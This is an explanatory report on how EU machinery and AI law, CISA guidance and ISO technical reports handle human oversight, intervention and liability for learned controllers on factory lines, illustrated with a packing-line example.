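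The controller that has to protect workers' hands is clearly a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires an outside assessment for machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define. A policy that keeps learning on the production line surely qualifies, but a manufacturer might argue that one frozen after training does not, and that it therefore needs no outside assessment and isn't high-risk.

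That reading would fit the list's purpose poorly. The Machinery Regulation reserves this stricter treatment for categories that pose serious risks and where, for example, standards are lacking or risk assessment methods are uncertain. Both can be true of a frozen neural network. Still, the wording allows the argument, and most of the learned controllers described so far train in a simulator before they start work.

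### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
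- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 separately requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article sets a maximum response time or requires a test in which a person prevents harm. At the jam station, the rollers could catch a hand long before anyone reached a stop button. The button might satisfy part of Article 14, but the Act's separate requirements on risk management, accuracy and robustness would have to protect against this injury.

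### How the two laws now fit together

The July 2026 amendment largely removed high-risk AI in machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act, so Article 14 will not apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14, the Act's other technical requirements, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The stated reason for the change is to avoid overlapping rules, and the amendment requires a consistent level of protection.

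| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its existing rules on learning control systems |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as some systems that assign work to people |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products; the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

The Act originally set August 2026 and August 2027 for its two groups of high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note updated in October 2026, says the Act partly applies and will take full effect in 2028. A packing line sold in 2027 may therefore have to meet the machinery rules on learning before any equivalent of Article 14, on human oversight, applies to it.

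The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over doesn't include Article 26, so the duty to give overseers competence and authority may be missing from the rules for machinery. Older EU workplace law covers part of the gap by requiring employers to train workers in using their equipment. But training does not give an operator the authority to stop a controller, as the phone calls at Yokkaichi showed.

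The amendment also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Because only a few articles of the Act still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, on a literal reading this duty covers the packing line's output controller but not the controller that protects workers' hands. The legislators may not have intended this.

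Article 14 will still apply directly to some industrial systems. Pressure equipment stays in the part of the Act where the high-risk rules apply in full, so a learned safety component on a pressure vessel could come under Article 14 from August 2028. The Act also lists as high-risk any system that assigns tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. This category would probably include a scheduler that adjusts work to each person's measured fatigue, though Pereira and colleagues found no validated system of this kind. A scheduler that only matches jobs to machines isn't in the category.

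### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a learning controller

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine's learning nor an operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. If the packing line has a safe limit of 60 packs a minute, the policy may learn that 55 works better than 45, but it may not exceed 60. An operator may not raise the limit either, whatever the reason.

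For a control system whose behaviour evolves, there are three more requirements:

- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- If its software ensures a safety function, it must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it remains inherently safe.

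The last requirement comes closest to a general right to intervene, but it doesn't specify who makes the correction, how quickly, or with what skill. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the intended learning and from interactions between machines that work as one line. If a line has several learned controllers, it would therefore be unwise to assess each one only by itself.

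Under the rules on control modes, the selected mode takes priority over all others except the emergency stop, so an operator may have to switch the line out of automatic mode before a manual speed command takes effect. The emergency stop must work in every mode and stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible. This rule requires the equipment to succeed once someone presses the button, but it does not cover the person's chance of pressing it in time.

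Even the controller that only raises output must follow the ergonomic rules. Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, and the principles they must consider include avoiding a "machine-determined work rate". A policy that sets the speed for people packing by hand imposes such a rate. A buffer between the line and the workers, or a pace control at their station, would help. Manufacturers must also consider avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which fits the evidence that people are poor at watching for rare faults.

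Plants that add a learned controller to an existing line should check whether this is a "substantial modification". The term means an unplanned change that creates a hazard or increases a risk and requires certain new protective measures, such as guards that involve changing the existing safety control system. A plant that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Keeping the new controller within the line's existing protected limits should usually avoid a substantial modification.

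EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised machinery standards cover AI yet, but the essential safety requirements apply in full. Until such standards exist, manufacturers of high-risk systems can rely on harmonised standards or common specifications made for the AI Act, where these cover the same requirements.

### Guidance for operational technology

Outside EU product law, the most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and written for critical infrastructure, but the packing line raises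 many of the same problems.

The guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety". It also advises plants to:

- be able to return to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds for doing so, for example when the AI's performance drops too far
- limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop
- include AI failures in existing safety and emergency procedures

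The advice from CISA and its partners limits active control but does not ban it. They recognise that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and suggest adding points where a person must intervene, based on safety thresholds or other sensors. On the packing line, the controller might change the speed by up to 5% on its own and need approval for anything larger. Waiting a minute for approval would be acceptable for changes that affect only output, but too slow to protect a worker's hand.

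The guidance's strongest warning is that "AI such as LLMs" (large language models) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This wording extends beyond language models, but it doesn't clearly cover a small learned policy that sets a speed. The guidance as a whole does cover reinforcement learning, and it cautions that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

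CISA and its partners go further than the Machinery Regulation on operator competence. They warn that operators may lose manual skills, and recommend training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also advise plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A monitor that checks the packing line once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks would produce about 432 false alarms a month. If the line has only one real fault in that time, a trained operator might reasonably start to ignore the alarms.

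Contracts can settle some questions of authority before installation. The guidance recommends that they specify when AI features can be switched off and let the operating company control this. Otherwise the company might have a legal duty to oversee a function that only the supplier can disable.

### Functional-safety documents and testing in China

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, connects AI with functional-safety engineering, the field that uses safety integrity levels. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It also grades AI systems by how closely they are involved in safety. On the packing line, the controller that protects hands would be in the most demanding group because it makes the safety decision itself. The controller that only raises output could be in the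 least demanding group if it is separated well enough from the safety functions. If it drove the line into the speed cap every hour, it could still affect safety indirectly, because the cap could fail each time it is needed.

TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so it doesn't oblige a plant to let a person intervene, to train that person or to show that intervention works. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in preparation in 2025, so a plant should check the status of each part before citing it in a contract. Requirements in a technical specification become binding only if a contract or law refers to them.

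At the "AI+" Industrial Ecosystem Conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December 2026, one forum focused on industrial agents' interoperability, collaboration and reliability testing, according to *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The Internet Society of China and the World Data Organization co-hosted the conference.

A conference forum can't impose duties on factories, so it doesn't require people to intervene, be competent or succeed. But its topics are relevant to handovers of control if the reliability tests include a planner overriding one of several agents.

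### What each text requires of people

| Text | Able to intervene | Competent to do so | Sure to succeed | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes, under Article 26 | No | Yes, for high-risk systems directly covered, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, through stop controls and the ability to correct a learning machine | Only in part: the manufacturer must indicate any special training needed | No, though the emergency stop itself must work | Yes, from January 2027 |
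| CISA guidance | Recommended | Recommended, including manual skills | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No |

### Responsibility after an override, or after none

A right to intervene can put the blame on a person who had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. The nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

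Suppose the packing line speeds up when it shouldn't and injures someone 20 seconds later. The operator was trained and had a stop button, so an investigator might conclude that they should have pressed the button. But the students in the formaldehyde experiment, who expected faults, took minutes to switch to manual control when they had no advice. An operator who stops the line needlessly may also have to explain the lost output. If a plant criticises operators for both mistakes, their right to intervene mainly determines who gets blamed.

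The Machinery Regulation best answers this objection for physical hazards. Manufacturers must first remove hazards where they can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. Emergency stops may back up other protection but not replace it, and foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. A slow response to a rare fault is surely foreseeable, so the packing line's manufacturer can't use the operator's button to justify the missing guard. The Regulation also requires designs that limit the need for operators to intervene. These rules don't protect a planner who is blamed for a late order, because a bad schedule is not a safety hazard.

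Article 14 requires effective oversight and specifically mentions overreliance, so in principle an operator with a button but no usable information would not meet its standard. But it sets no response time and requires no test, so a plant may discover only after an accident that its oversight was ineffective.

The statement by CISA and its partners that people are responsible for safety is more open to the objection. In context, "people" includes those who design tools and safeguards as well as the operator on duty. The guidance also recommends clear roles for everyone involved, partly to avoid confusion over liability. Clear roles are useful only if each person can control what they are responsible for. It would be unfair, for example, to make the night-shift operator responsible for every decision of a learned controller, even if a document assigned that role clearly.

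The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective speed controller injures a worker and an operator also failed to stop the line, the manufacturer can't use the operator's failure to reduce what it owes the worker. But if the operator is the one injured, their own fault may reduce their compensation. A person with the right to intervene could therefore end up in a worse legal position than a colleague who has no such right.

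The directive does not cover a company's lost production or damage to equipment used only for business. If a planner's override ruins a shift's output, or a planner wrongly lets the scheduler continue, contracts and national employment law determine who bears the loss.

A plant needs to know who or what gave each command. CISA and its partners recommend logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of human users and ordinary machines. In the EU, machines must also collect evidence of changes to their software, including authorised ones, according to *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, an article in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas. The Machinery Regulation requires logs of interventions and safety decisions only to show authorities that the machine complies. These logs might not record what the operator's screen displayed,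 when the alarm sounded or whether an attempted override took effect, so a plant that wants to judge its operators fairly has to record those things itself.
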